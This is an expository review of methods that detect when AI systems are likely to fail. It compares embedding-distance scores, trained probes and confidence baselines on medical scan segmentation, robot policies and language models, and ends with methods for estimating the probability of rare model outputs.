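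They also prove a bound that helps explain why the score overlaps so much with the logits. A change can alter the model's answer only if it moves the logits by at least the gap between the two highest logits divided by √2. If the gap is 3, the logits have to move by at least 2.1. The gap is closely related to confidence, so only the size of the movement can add information that confidence doesn't already provide. Among unaltered images with similar gaps, the size of the movement had an AUROC of 0.515 for detecting errors, barely better than guessing.

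The consistency score did help when the model's confidence was misleading. Kalita and Singh attacked images with small changes designed to cause errors, and the score separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83. MSP's AUROC was 0.37, worse than guessing, because the model tended to be more confident on the attacked images. The score also improved on the gap between the logits for noisy CIFAR-10 images, but a combination trained on some kinds of change lost its advantage on others. They also cite a later benchmark of medical images under changed conditions, in which no single score was always best.

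## How well have they worked on medical scans and robots?

Most tests so far have used classifiers that assign one label to each photograph. A segmentation network for medical scans labels every point of a three-dimensional image, and a robot chooses a series of actions, each of which changes what its cameras record next. In both cases, a monitor has to combine many embeddings into one warning.

### From a lung scan to one score

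González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation*, monitored an nnU-Net (a widely used segmentation network) that marks signs of infection in chest CT scans. They trained it on 160 scans of Covid-19 patients from several countries and kept another 39 for testing. Because real lesions are scattered through the lungs, even a trained radiologist may not immediately notice when the network marks the wrong places.

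The monitor turns a scan into a score as follows:

1. Divide the scan into blocks of 256 × 256 × 28 voxels (the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels), with neighbouring blocks overlapping by half.
2. Run each block through the encoder, the half of the network that condenses the image, and take the activations at its end.
3. Average neighbouring activations until fewer than 10,000 numbers remain. These are the block's embedding.
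4. Compute the squared Mahalanobis distance from this embedding to the mean of all training blocks. There are no classes here, so one mean and one covariance matrix are enough.
5. Copy the distance to every voxel in the block, give more weight to voxels near the centre, and combine the overlapping blocks into a map of the whole scan.
6. Average the map to get the scan's score.

The averaging in step 3 keeps the computation manageable. With 1,000 samples, estimating the covariance matrix took 69 seconds for embeddings of 10,000 numbers and almost two hours for embeddings of 20,000.

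The averaging in step 6 can hide a local problem. A scan of 512 × 512 × 69 voxels, the average size in the training data, gives about 36 blocks before any resampling. If one block has ten times the usual distance and the others are normal, the scan's score rises by only about 25%.

González and colleagues set the threshold at the score that 95% of training scans fall below. New scans tend to lie farther out than the training scans, even if they come from the same source. In the first test below, the published error rates imply that the monitor flagged about 14% of ordinary test scans instead of 5%. For a second network, HighResNet, the same procedure flagged about 74% of them, although the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was a respectable 0.84. Setting the threshold on held-out scans should reduce these false alarms.

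The choice of layer also mattered. Embeddings from the end of the encoder, halfway through the network, gave an AUROC of 0.96. Those from the last block gave only 0.50, although embeddings for classifiers usually come from just before the output.

### Seven kinds of unfamiliar CT scan

The tests covered scans from two other public collections, test scans with artificial artefacts or changes of geometry, scans from the group's own hospital, and scans of the wrong part of the body. The table gives the AUROC for telling each of these sets from ordinary test scans. "Dropout" runs the network ten times with random units switched off, and "flips" runs it on eight flipped copies of the scan. Both score a scan by how much the results disagree. The last column gives the share of unfamiliar scans that the distance monitor accepted.

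| Unfamiliar scans | MSP | Dropout | Flips | Distance | Accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two public collections | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 4 |
| Artificial artefacts | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 45 |
| Scaled, rotated or shifted | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 24 |
| Own hospital, Covid-19 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 14 |
| Own hospital, other conditions | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 18 |
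| Spleen | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 7 |
| Colon | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0 |

The distance method did best on every group but one. It accepted many of the scans with artefacts, but some of these acceptances were correct because the network still segmented many of the mildly altered scans well.

On MRI scans of the hippocampus and the prostate, distance separated familiar from unfamiliar datasets perfectly. This is probably an easier problem, because a monitor can detect a new dataset from its brightness and field of view. Brightness differs between datasets because hospitals don't calibrate it to a common standard.

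### Unfamiliar scans that the network segmented well

These AUROCs measure how well a score identifies where a scan came from. González and colleagues measured segmentation quality with the Dice score, which is twice the number of voxels that both the network and the radiologists marked, divided by the number the network marked plus the number the radiologists marked. If each marks 1,000 voxels and 600 are the same, the Dice score is 0.6. They counted a segmentation as a failure if its Dice score was below 0.6.

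The first version of the study, *Detecting when pre-trained nnU-Net models fail silently for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (Gonzalez, Gotkowski and colleagues, 2021), reports the average Dice score of the scans that each monitor accepted. The test set had 35 ordinary scans and 120 from three other sources. The counts in the table are derived from the published error rates.

| Score | Ordinary scans accepted | Other scans accepted | Average Dice of accepted scans |
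|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 32 of 35 | 70 of 120 | 0.58 |
| Dropout | 29 of 35 | 22 of 120 | 0.61 |
| Distance | 31 of 35 | 6 of 120 | 0.74 |

The distance monitor accepted six outside scans, all with Dice scores above 0.6, so it let through no failures from the other sources. But the comparison favours distance, because it accepted only 37 scans in total, while dropout accepted 51 and MSP 102. A monitor that rejected every outside scan would also get a high average. A fairer test would have each monitor accept the same number of scans.

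The monitor refused many scans that the network had segmented well. In one example from the 2022 study, a scan with a badly wrong segmentation scored 0.61 and one with a good segmentation scored 0.43, and both were over the threshold. At the group's own hospital, the network did much worse on patients with other conditions than on Covid-19 patients, but scans from both kinds of patient had similar distances. The distance rose because the scans came from a new hospital, and it was a poor guide to which of them the network could segment well.

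With artificial changes, distance rose as the segmentations got worse. The Fréchet distance also tracked accuracy best when researchers made the changes themselves and varied their strength.

The monitor also missed failures on familiar scans when the lesions were very small or unlike those in the training data. Dropout and flips weren't good at judging segmentation quality either. In Bernhardt and colleagues' comparison of medical classifiers, no score consistently beat the softmax baseline on ordinary images, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to lung scans.

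A calibration measure in the same study could mislead a hospital choosing a monitor. The measure compares the average Dice score in each group of scans with one minus their average uncertainty. Temperature scaling, which softens the network's probabilities, had an error of 0.02 on the two public collections, compared with 0.15 for distance. It got this result by giving most scans nearly the same uncertainty. If the average Dice score is 0.6 and every scan gets an uncertainty of 0.4, the calibration error is zero, but the hospital can't use those uncertainties to separate good segmentations from bad ones.

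### Why a robot needs a warning during the task

A radiologist can reject a bad segmentation before anyone acts on it, but a robot acts on its mistakes immediately. If it grips a dish poorly, the dish may break a second later. Errors also accumulate, because a slightly wrong movement can put the robot in a position that its training didn't cover, which makes the next movement worse. A useful monitor therefore has to warn partway through the task, using only what has happened so far.

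*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) gives two reasons why it is difficult to train a monitor on examples of failure. Causing failures on purpose can damage the robot or its surroundings, and a robot can fail in so many ways that no collection of labelled examples will cover them all.

The FIPER monitor learns only from successful runs. It monitors policies (networks that choose a robot's actions) trained to imitate human demonstrations. At each decision, the policy samples a short sequence of future actions from a learned distribution. The robot carries out the first few, and the policy then uses new observations to sample another sequence.

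FIPER's first score measures how unfamiliar the policy's observations are. One network with fixed random weights turns each observation's embedding into a vector, and a second network learns to reproduce these vectors on successful runs. The gap between the two outputs tends to be larger for unfamiliar embeddings because the second network wasn't trained on them. Like distance from a reference set, the gap measures unfamiliarity, but the monitor doesn't need to store the set.

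The second score measures uncertainty in the policy's actions. FIPER draws many action sequences for the same observation, divides space into cells, and computes the entropy of the robot hand's predicted positions over those cells. If ten draws all fall in one cell, the entropy is 0 bits. If five go left around an obstacle and five go right, it is 1 bit, and if all ten fall in different cells, it is 3.3 bits. Variance could give the opposite ranking. Five positions at −10 and five at 10 have a variance of 100, while ten positions spaced one unit apart, each in its own cell, have a variance of 8.25. Entropy is the better measure here because a policy that has learned two good routes isn't confused, even though its predicted positions are far apart.

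FIPER adds up each of its two scores over a short window of recent decisions and raises an alarm only if both sums are above their thresholds. It uses a window because a score from a single moment causes many false alarms. An earlier method adds up the score over the whole run, but failed runs usually last longer than successful ones, so their totals grow larger anyway, and most of the run is over by the time the monitor raises an alarm.

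### What FIPER's two scores add to each other

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, with changes such as new block sizes or a different starting position for a rope. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged, so random guessing scores 0.5. "Clusters" is an earlier method that measures the distance from an embedding to the nearest cluster of embeddings from successful runs. The last column shows when FIPER raised its alarm, as a share of the maximum run length, averaged over the failures it caught.

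| Task | Clusters | Observations only | Actions only | FIPER | Alarm time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 32 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 28 |
| Pushing a T-shape | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 32 |
| Folding a rope (real) | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 33 |
| Pushing a chair (real) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 27 |
| Average | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 30 |

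On the simulated tasks, the action score alone did about as well as the combination. The combination did better on the two real tasks, especially pushing the chair. The cluster distance was best at stacking, but over all five tasks it flagged about three quarters of the successful runs. It mostly detected that something had changed, including changes the policy could cope with.

FIPER's false alarm rate is less reassuring than its accuracy. The version in the table caught 92% of failures but also flagged 35% of successful runs. Another way of setting the thresholds caught 72% of failures and flagged 16% of successful runs. Its balanced accuracy was the same, but its alarms came 47% of the way through the longest allowed run.

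Unlike the version in the table, that second version has a formal guarantee, which limits the share of successful runs it flags if they resemble the runs used to set the thresholds. The guarantee also requires separate runs for training the observation score and for setting the thresholds, but Römer and colleagues used the same runs for both. For the real tasks they had only ten runs, too few to support a false alarm rate much below one in 11 without assumptions about the tail.

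### Probes trained on failed runs

Failures are much easier to collect in simulation, and recent robot policies fail often. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026), two of these models, OpenVLA and π0, completed 51.0% and 84.2% of their runs on a standard set of simulated household tasks. A third, π0.5, completed 40.3% on a harder set and just over 60% on a real robot arm.

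Park and colleagues trained a probe, a small recurrent network, to give each step of a run a failure score based on the model's embeddings. They knew only whether each run had failed, and most steps in a failed run are normal. Their training method therefore pushes the highest score in each failed run above the highest score in each successful one. It then finds where the score rises most sharply in a failed run and pushes the scores after that point above those before it. When they instead labelled every step of a failed run as a failure, balanced accuracy fell by about 19 points.

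The next table compares this probe with two distance scores and with SAFE-MLP, an earlier probe that does label every step of a failed run. Each pair of figures gives balanced accuracy, first on tasks the monitor was trained on and then on new tasks.

| Model and setting | Mahalanobis | kNN | SAFE-MLP | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.67, 0.51 | 0.76, 0.64 | 0.82, 0.78 | 0.85, 0.83 |
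| π0, simulated | 0.79, 0.63 | 0.58, 0.62 | 0.87, 0.80 | 0.89, 0.89 |
| π0.5, simulated | 0.64, 0.61 | 0.54, 0.70 | 0.79, 0.64 | 0.86, 0.71 |
| π0.5, real, cubes | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.67, 0.66 | 0.99, 0.80 | 0.97, 0.91 |
| π0.5, real, kitchen | 0.78, 0.63 | 0.69, 0.64 | 0.78, 0.88 | 0.97, 0.97 |

The probes usually performed much better. The main exception was π0.5 on new simulated tasks, where kNN distance did almost as well as Hide-and-Seek and better than SAFE-MLP. Park and colleagues also tested FIPER's action score in simulation, where it reached only 0.59 to 0.67. This may be partly because each of FIPER's original policies had learned a single task, while the monitors in this comparison had to cover many.

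Besides accuracy, Park and colleagues report a time-weighted accuracy, which gives less credit to late alarms. The difference between the two figures implies a range for the average alarm time. For π0 on familiar tasks, Mahalanobis distance raised its alarms on average roughly 15% to 25% of the way through a failed run, and Hide-and-Seek roughly 38% to 50%. A language model that annotated the videos put the start of the failure at 48% on average. Mahalanobis distance missed more failures or raised more false alarms than Hide-and-Seek, but its earlier alarms gave it the better time-weighted accuracy, 0.715 compared with 0.693.

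### Alarms before the mistake

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the timing of alarms directly. A language model marked the moment in each failed run when the mistake became apparent, and an alarm counted only if it came by then. Their probe, VLA-TuG, trains only on the part of a failed run before this moment, because later steps show what a dropped object looks like, which doesn't help predict that the robot is about to drop one.

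They plotted the share of failures caught in time against the share of successful runs flagged (the false alarm rate). They then took the area under this curve up to a false alarm rate of 40%, as a percentage of the largest possible area. A score that flags failed and successful runs at the same rate gets at most 20%. The table again lists familiar tasks first and new tasks second. SAFE-LSTM is a recurrent version of the earlier probe.

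| Test | Mahalanobis | SAFE-LSTM | VLA-TuG |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, ten simulated tasks | 85.7, 40.2 | 75.5, 34.9 | 75.1, 47.9 |
| GR00T, ten simulated tasks | 70.7, 29.2 | 74.1, 51.2 | 70.5, 47.4 |
| GR00T, new tasks | 69.6, 30.6 | 64.6, 40.4 | 67.9, 40.2 |
| GR00T, new combinations | 64.4, 22.3 | 64.7, 41.2 | 67.0, 47.0 |
| GR00T, new skills | 71.2, 15.9 | 62.5, 30.1 | 67.8, 39.0 |
| Real robot | 43.0, 19.6 | 44.5, 25.1 | 47.6, 25.8 |

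On familiar tasks, Mahalanobis distance beat VLA-TuG in four of the six tests, which is consistent with the early alarms in Park and colleagues' results. On new tasks it did worse than VLA-TuG every time, and its score fell steadily across the last three GR00T tests as the tasks became less familiar. When the robot had to use a skill, such as stacking, that was absent from the monitor's training data, Mahalanobis distance scored below 20%.

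### When labelled failures help

The distance baselines in both studies used failed runs as well as successful ones. Podolinsky and colleagues, for example, score a step by how much closer its embedding lies to failed steps than to successful ones. The results therefore mostly compare two ways of using the same failures, and neither study compares labelled failures with distance from successful runs alone. A direct test of how much labelled failures help would keep the detector the same and vary the number of failed runs, starting from zero.

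Still, the results resemble those for the lung scans. A new task can move the embeddings away from the training data whether the robot is about to succeed or fail, just as a new hospital moved the embeddings of both good and bad segmentations. A probe can learn to ignore some of these shifts if its training data include both successes and failures under varied conditions. When the task stays the same, there is less irrelevant shift, and distance can work as well as a probe or better.

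Labelled failures also let an engineer estimate how often an alarm is correct. If half of all runs fail, and a monitor catches at least 60% of failures in time and flags at most 20% of successful runs, at least 75% of its alarms are correct. The engineer needs failed runs to establish the 60%. Podolinsky and colleagues set thresholds to meet targets for both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. In 4 to 7 of 14 tests, depending on the target, their procedure returned no threshold because it couldn't support both targets. In the remaining tests, both targets held on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false alarm target held in 40% to 86% of those remaining tests.

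Labeling failures can be cheap. Podolinsky and colleagues spent about one cent per failed run to have a language model mark the time and type of failure, and less than $50 on all annotations. Obtaining failures that resemble the ones a robot will meet later is harder. VLA-TuG's early detection score fell from 67.8 to 39.0 when the skill was new, and it was 25.8 on new tasks with the real robot.

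## Do they work for language models?

A robot monitor has to turn the embeddings from a whole run into one warning. This is harder with language models, because they compute an embedding for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so an answer of 100 tokens produces 3,200 embeddings of 4,096 numbers each.

Language models also have no fixed classes. We could treat each possible next token as a class, but there are tens of thousands of them, and several may continue a sentence equally well. Most methods therefore fit one normal distribution to all the reference embeddings, as González and colleagues did for lung scans.

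Choosing the reference set is harder still. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model's pre-training data are enormous and usually secret. Even an engineer with access might not want to use them, because a model can do badly on tasks its training data covered. Vazhentsev and colleagues instead use embeddings from answers they know to be good.

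### A few very large dimensions

In many transformers, a few dimensions of the embedding have values far larger than the rest. Suppose one of 4,096 coordinates has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, while the others have mean 0 and variance 1. The average squared distance between two random embeddings is then 20,000 from that one coordinate and 8,190 from all the others together. Scaling every embedding to length one doesn't remove the large coordinate's influence, because two embeddings with 500 in that coordinate have a cosine similarity of about 0.98 even if their other coordinates are unrelated.

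The Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance, so in this example the large coordinate counts no more than any other. This works less well if only certain tokens have huge values. Suppose a coordinate is near 1,000 for 1% of tokens and otherwise varies around 0 with variance 1. Its overall variance is about 9,900, so an ordinary token that moves five of its usual standard deviations along this coordinate adds only 0.0025 to the squared distance, while each token with a huge value adds about 99.

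*Enhancing Two Steps Textual Anomaly Detection through Anisotropy Mitigation* (Fihey, Labeau and Mozharovskyi, 2026) reports that the geometry of pre-trained text embeddings can hinder distance-based detectors, and that a simple adjustment to the embeddings significantly improves detection. The detectors also seemed to work better with embeddings from models trained to capture similarity of meaning. Most of the paper's tests are of detecting unusual texts rather than wrong answers.

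*Forewarned is Forearmed* (Allesiardo, Caubrière and Vielzeuf, 2026) studies SONAR, which encodes a whole sentence as one vector that a decoder can turn back into text. The paper finds that certain dimensions are sensitive to perturbations and can indicate that decoding has gone wrong. It also presents an accurate detector based on the consistency between successive rounds of encoding and decoding. A check like this needs no reference set, but it only tests whether decoding recovers the original sentence, so a false sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" could pass.

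### Unfamiliar articles and sentences

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested embedding distances on a model that summarises BBC news articles and another that translates English into French. They averaged the last-layer embeddings of the input tokens into one vector and those of the output tokens into another, then computed a Mahalanobis distance for each vector. For the relative version, they measured the background distance from general web text.

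The simplest baseline was perplexity, which is low when the model assigns high probabilities to the tokens it writes. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing unfamiliar texts from BBC articles.

| Unfamiliar texts | Perplexity | Input distance | Relative input distance | Output distance | Relative output distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.424 | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
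| Other news publishers | 0.665 | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Forum discussions | 0.800 | 0.977 | 0.997 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.998 |

On CNN and Daily Mail articles, perplexity did worse than guessing, because it tended to be lower there than on BBC articles. A common failure was to summarise a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". A model can assign a high probability to a stock phrase like this, even though the phrase looks nothing like a real summary. Ren and colleagues suggest that such outputs explain why the output distance did better than the input distance on news.

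For translation, the relative input distance had an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.97 on eight of nine test sets. On the ninth, legal texts, it was 0.39. These texts share more words with the training data than any other test set does, and the model translated them well, so accepting them was correct for a monitor meant to catch bad translations.

### Deciding which summaries to withhold

Ren and colleagues also tested whether the scores predict output quality. They call withholding outputs with low predicted quality "selective generation". They had crowd workers rate summaries from 1 to 5 for four of the datasets, and used an automatic measure to rate the translations.

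The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between each score and quality. This is the share of output pairs that the score ranks in the right order minus the share it ranks in the wrong order. A value of 0 means the score has no relation to quality. "Familiar" means the kind of text the model was trained on.

| Score | Summaries, familiar | Summaries, all | Translations, familiar | Translations, all |
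|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Relative input distance | 0.015 | 0.336 | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Relative output distance | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.086 | 0.170 |
| Perplexity and output distance | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.323 | 0.356 |

Distance had almost no relation to summary quality among the BBC articles. It predicted quality well on the pooled summaries largely because it separated the datasets, and the model summarised some datasets much better than others. Perplexity instead did poorly within the chat dialogues, where its correlation with quality fell to 0.068.

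The combined score in the last row is the sum of the percentile ranks of the two scores. A summary at the 40th percentile of perplexity and the 90th of distance gets 130, so it ranks as worse than one at the 60th percentile of both, which gets 120. This rule withheld Reddit stories and dialogues first, and kept nearly all the BBC and CNN summaries until it had withheld about 30% of the total.

The case for distance alone is weaker. For translation, distance beat perplexity only when the system withheld more than 65% of its outputs. For summaries, a separate model that judges whether the article supports the summary did far better than distance on familiar BBC articles, with a correlation of 0.337, and about as well on the pooled data, with 0.381, though it takes more computation.

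### Distances for each token

Averaging all the embeddings in an answer can hide unusual tokens. For example, if a coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, a token at 3 and another at −3 average to 0, the centre of the distribution, even though each has a squared distance of 9 from it.

Vazhentsev and colleagues found that distances computed from averaged embeddings were mostly no better than chance at ranking the answers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They developed a score that keeps the tokens separate:

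1. Ask the model a set of training questions and keep the answers that pass a test of correctness.
2. At each layer, compute the mean and covariance matrix of the token embeddings in those answers.
3. For a new answer, compute the Mahalanobis distance of each token and average the distances. This gives one number per layer.
4. For the relative version, subtract a background distance computed from the model's responses to other prompts.
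5. Condense the layer scores into ten numbers and combine them with a linear regression, fitted to answers of known quality.

Keeping only good answers in step 1 made a large difference on some tasks, and the middle layers usually worked better than the last one.

They measure success with the prediction rejection ratio, which captures how fast average quality rises as the system rejects its most suspicious answers. The ratio is 0 for a random rejection order, 1 for the best possible order, and negative if the system tends to reject its better answers first.

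The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. Sequence probability is the product of the answer's token probabilities. The "trained classifier" is SAPLMA, a small network trained to predict truthfulness directly from a middle-layer embedding. The method in the last row combines distance and probability using a separate rule with its own tuned settings.

| Score | TruthfulQA | CoQA | SciQ | TriviaQA | GSM8k | MMLU |
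|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.277 | 0.450 | 0.582 | 0.687 | 0.380 | 0.405 |
| Trained classifier | 0.112 | 0.082 | 0.388 | 0.522 | 0.598 | 0.481 |
| Relative distance | 0.251 | 0.324 | 0.542 | 0.394 | 0.606 | 0.504 |
| Distance and probability, regression | 0.353 | 0.419 | 0.542 | 0.702 | 0.642 | 0.816 |
| Distance and probability, hybrid | 0.308 | 0.450 | 0.653 | 0.646 | 0.592 | 0.609 |

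Distance did better than sequence probability on mathematical word problems (GSM8k) and multiple-choice questions (MMLU). It did worse on the other four tasks, by a wide margin on trivia. Across all 16 comparisons, which include summarisation and long medical answers, distance did better in 10.

The combinations did better overall, but adding probability didn't always help. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the ratio was 0.385 for the plain distance score, 0.582 for sequence probability, and only 0.178 for the regression that used both. *ShiftGuard* found a similar drop when it combined distance with an image classifier's confidence.

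All the distance scores in the table use labelled answers, both to build the reference set and to fit the regression, so they don't show how well distance would work without labels. The trained classifier also uses labels, though, and distance beat it on five of the six tasks. Distances may be an efficient way to summarise embeddings when labels are scarce, since 200 to 500 labelled answers often gave results only slightly worse than thousands did.

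Vazhentsev and colleagues also tested the scores on individual claims within long answers by Mistral 7B. The AUROC for detecting false claims was 0.647 for relative distance and 0.620 for the probability of the claim's tokens. A more refined probability score reached 0.716, and combining it with distance raised the AUROC modestly, to 0.750.

The main practical advantage of the combined scores is speed. They added 5% to 8% to the time needed to generate an answer, while methods that sample several answers added 315% to 700%. The tests covered only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about much larger ones.

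### Results on unseen tasks

A company may use its model for tasks that the monitor's labelled answers don't cover. To simulate this, Vazhentsev and colleagues trained each monitor on all but one of the datasets and tested it on the remaining one. The table again gives the prediction rejection ratio for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Score | SamSum | MedQUAD | TruthfulQA | SciQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
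| Sequence probability | 0.218 | 0.356 | 0.277 | 0.582 | 0.405 |
| Trained classifier | 0.075 | 0.129 | 0.009 | 0.091 | −0.097 |
| Distance and probability, regression | 0.314 | 0.304 | 0.122 | 0.598 | 0.681 |
| Distance and probability, hybrid | 0.229 | 0.355 | 0.283 | 0.644 | 0.770 |

The trained classifier was close to useless on new tasks. The regression did worse than sequence probability on medical questions (MedQUAD) and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The hybrid avoided large drops in performance but improved substantially only on MMLU.

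That gain on MMLU is hard to interpret. The hybrid did better without MMLU training data (0.770) than with it (0.609), so something other than familiarity with the task must have affected the result, possibly the different tuning of the two versions. The results on other tasks support adding distance to probability as a small improvement that probably won't do much harm on a new task.

### Several answers to one question

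Another group of methods replaces the reference set with the model's own answers. If a model answers the same question five times and the embeddings of the answers are far apart, it may be guessing. EigenScore, one of the baselines in Vazhentsev and colleagues' study, measures this spread with the eigenvalues of the embeddings' covariance matrix, which are larger when the answers are more scattered. On the six tasks in the study's first table for Llama, EigenScore beat sequence probability only on GSM8k (0.430 compared with 0.380).

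*Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026) describes a more elaborate measure of spread. The method attaches the question to each sampled answer, since an answer like "1912" means little alone, and embeds each pair with a separate model. It then builds a graph in which similar answers have strong links, turns the graph into a matrix called a heat kernel, and computes the entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues.

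Suppose a model gives five answers, and the link between any two is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. With the standard heat kernel and a diffusion time of 1, the entropy is about 0.16 if all five agree, 1.06 if they split three to two, and 1.61 if all five differ. So the score distinguishes a model that alternates between two answers from one that gives a different answer each time.

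Neither measure can detect an error that the model repeats every time. If a model has learned a popular misconception, for example, all five of its answers may agree.

### Warnings before the answer is finished

Most of these scores rate a finished answer, but a user may want to stop a bad response while the model is still writing it. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) compares alarms on 24 failed responses from the language model Apertus. An alarm that went off only when a response reached its length limit had an AUROC of 0.9999 for identifying failed responses, but it gave no early warnings.

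A score based on the probabilities of recent tokens had almost the same AUROC and caught one of the 24 failures early. A probe trained on the model's hidden states caught 11 early, and an adapted version caught nearly all of them. These results show that AUROC on finished responses doesn't measure whether a score warns in time. They don't show that a distance score would warn in time, because these are trained probes.

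### How often will a rare output occur?

Developers may also want to know how often a model will produce a particular bad output, without identifying the inputs that cause it. If the output occurs once in a billion prompts, ordinary testing will probably miss it. It could still matter for a model that answers billions of prompts, and it may become much more common if people search for prompts that trigger it.

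The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, proposes to estimate such probabilities from the model's internal activations. Suppose a harmful output occurs only when 20 features inside the network are active together. If each feature is active on one prompt in ten, and the features are independent, the chance that all 20 are active is 10⁻²⁰. That is too small to measure directly, but anyone with access to the activations could measure the 20 separate rates.

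The estimate depends heavily on the features being independent. If the same prompts activate all 20 features, the true chance is one in ten. Much of the research problem is finding a description of the activations in which independence roughly holds.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested a simple version. They used small transformers with one, two or four layers and generated random inputs from eight distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. The rare event was a chosen token becoming the model's top prediction. They found the true probabilities by running more than 4 billion inputs, and picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, too few to expect to see the event even once.

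Their main method for extrapolating from activations uses the last embedding, just before the model computes its logits. It rescales the embeddings so that every direction has variance 1, as the Mahalanobis distance does. It then finds the shortest vector that would make the model output the chosen token, and splits each embedding into a part along that direction and a remainder. It then pairs every part along that direction with every remainder, treating the two as independent.

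For example, suppose the token appears when two numbers add up to more than 9, and three inputs give the pairs (5, 1), (1, 5) and (2, 2). None of these inputs produces the token, but pairing each first number with each second number gives nine combinations, and one of them, (5, 5), does produce it, so the estimate is 1/9. With 65,536 inputs there are about 4 billion combinations, which is enough to estimate probabilities near one in a billion. But if a large first number always came with a small second one, the true probability would be zero.

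A simpler version fits a normal distribution to the gap between the chosen token's logit and the highest logit. If the gap averages −10 with a standard deviation of 2, it must rise five standard deviations above its mean for the token to have the highest logit, which has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. As with a normal distribution fitted to distances, this estimate can be badly wrong if the tail is heavy.

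Wu and Hilton compared these methods with importance sampling, which makes inputs that are likely to succeed more common and corrects for the change. If certain inputs become 100,000 times as likely, each success among them counts as 1/100,000 of a success. If 10% of the samples are such successes, the estimate is one in a million.

They scored an estimate q of a true probability p with the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. Overestimating by a factor of ten gives a loss of about 1.4, and underestimating by the same factor gives about 6.7. This suits safety work, where underestimating a risk is usually worse than overestimating it.

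Importance sampling tended to give the best estimates. Extrapolating from activations did worse, but still beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because it can give a positive estimate without finding any inputs that trigger the output, which importance sampling has to do. Their results don't yet show that extrapolation works when the search for such inputs fails. They also adjusted each method's raw estimates with a curve fitted to minimise the loss, and fitting that curve requires some events whose true probabilities are known.

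### Tails of behaviour

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) defines the tail by what the model writes. It studies responses of at least 20,000 tokens and responses that consist almost entirely of repetition. Its method, RARETRAP, only requires sending prompts and reading responses.

RARETRAP uses the token embeddings of a second model, the surrogate, to create prompts of 40 more or less random tokens. For each prompt, it draws 200 normally distributed numbers, maps them to 40 points in the surrogate's embedding space and replaces each point with the nearest token.

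The method then works towards the tail in stages, with more stages for rarer events. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the longest 10% of responses to the first 1,000 prompts had at least 1,425 tokens. RARETRAP started from those 100 prompts to generate a new set of 1,000 prompts whose responses were all at least that long. About 18% of this set reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.18, or about 0.018.

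The table shows the estimated probability that a response reaches 20,000 tokens, with prompts generated from two different surrogates.

| Model | Model as its own surrogate | Qwen3-0.6B as surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.995 | 0.385 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 0.545 | 0.009 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.305 | 0.018 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.019 | 0.090 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.004 | 0.016 |
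| Qwen3-14B | 0.003 | 0.004 |

Using a different surrogate changed Nemotron's result by a factor of almost 60. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn that these figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. They are more useful for comparing models on the same prompts.

With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the estimate was 0.013 for GPT-5.4 and 0.0003 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting. This comparison needs care because the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude. If no blocked prompt can produce a long response, the rate among the remaining prompts is about 0.0012, nearly four times as high.

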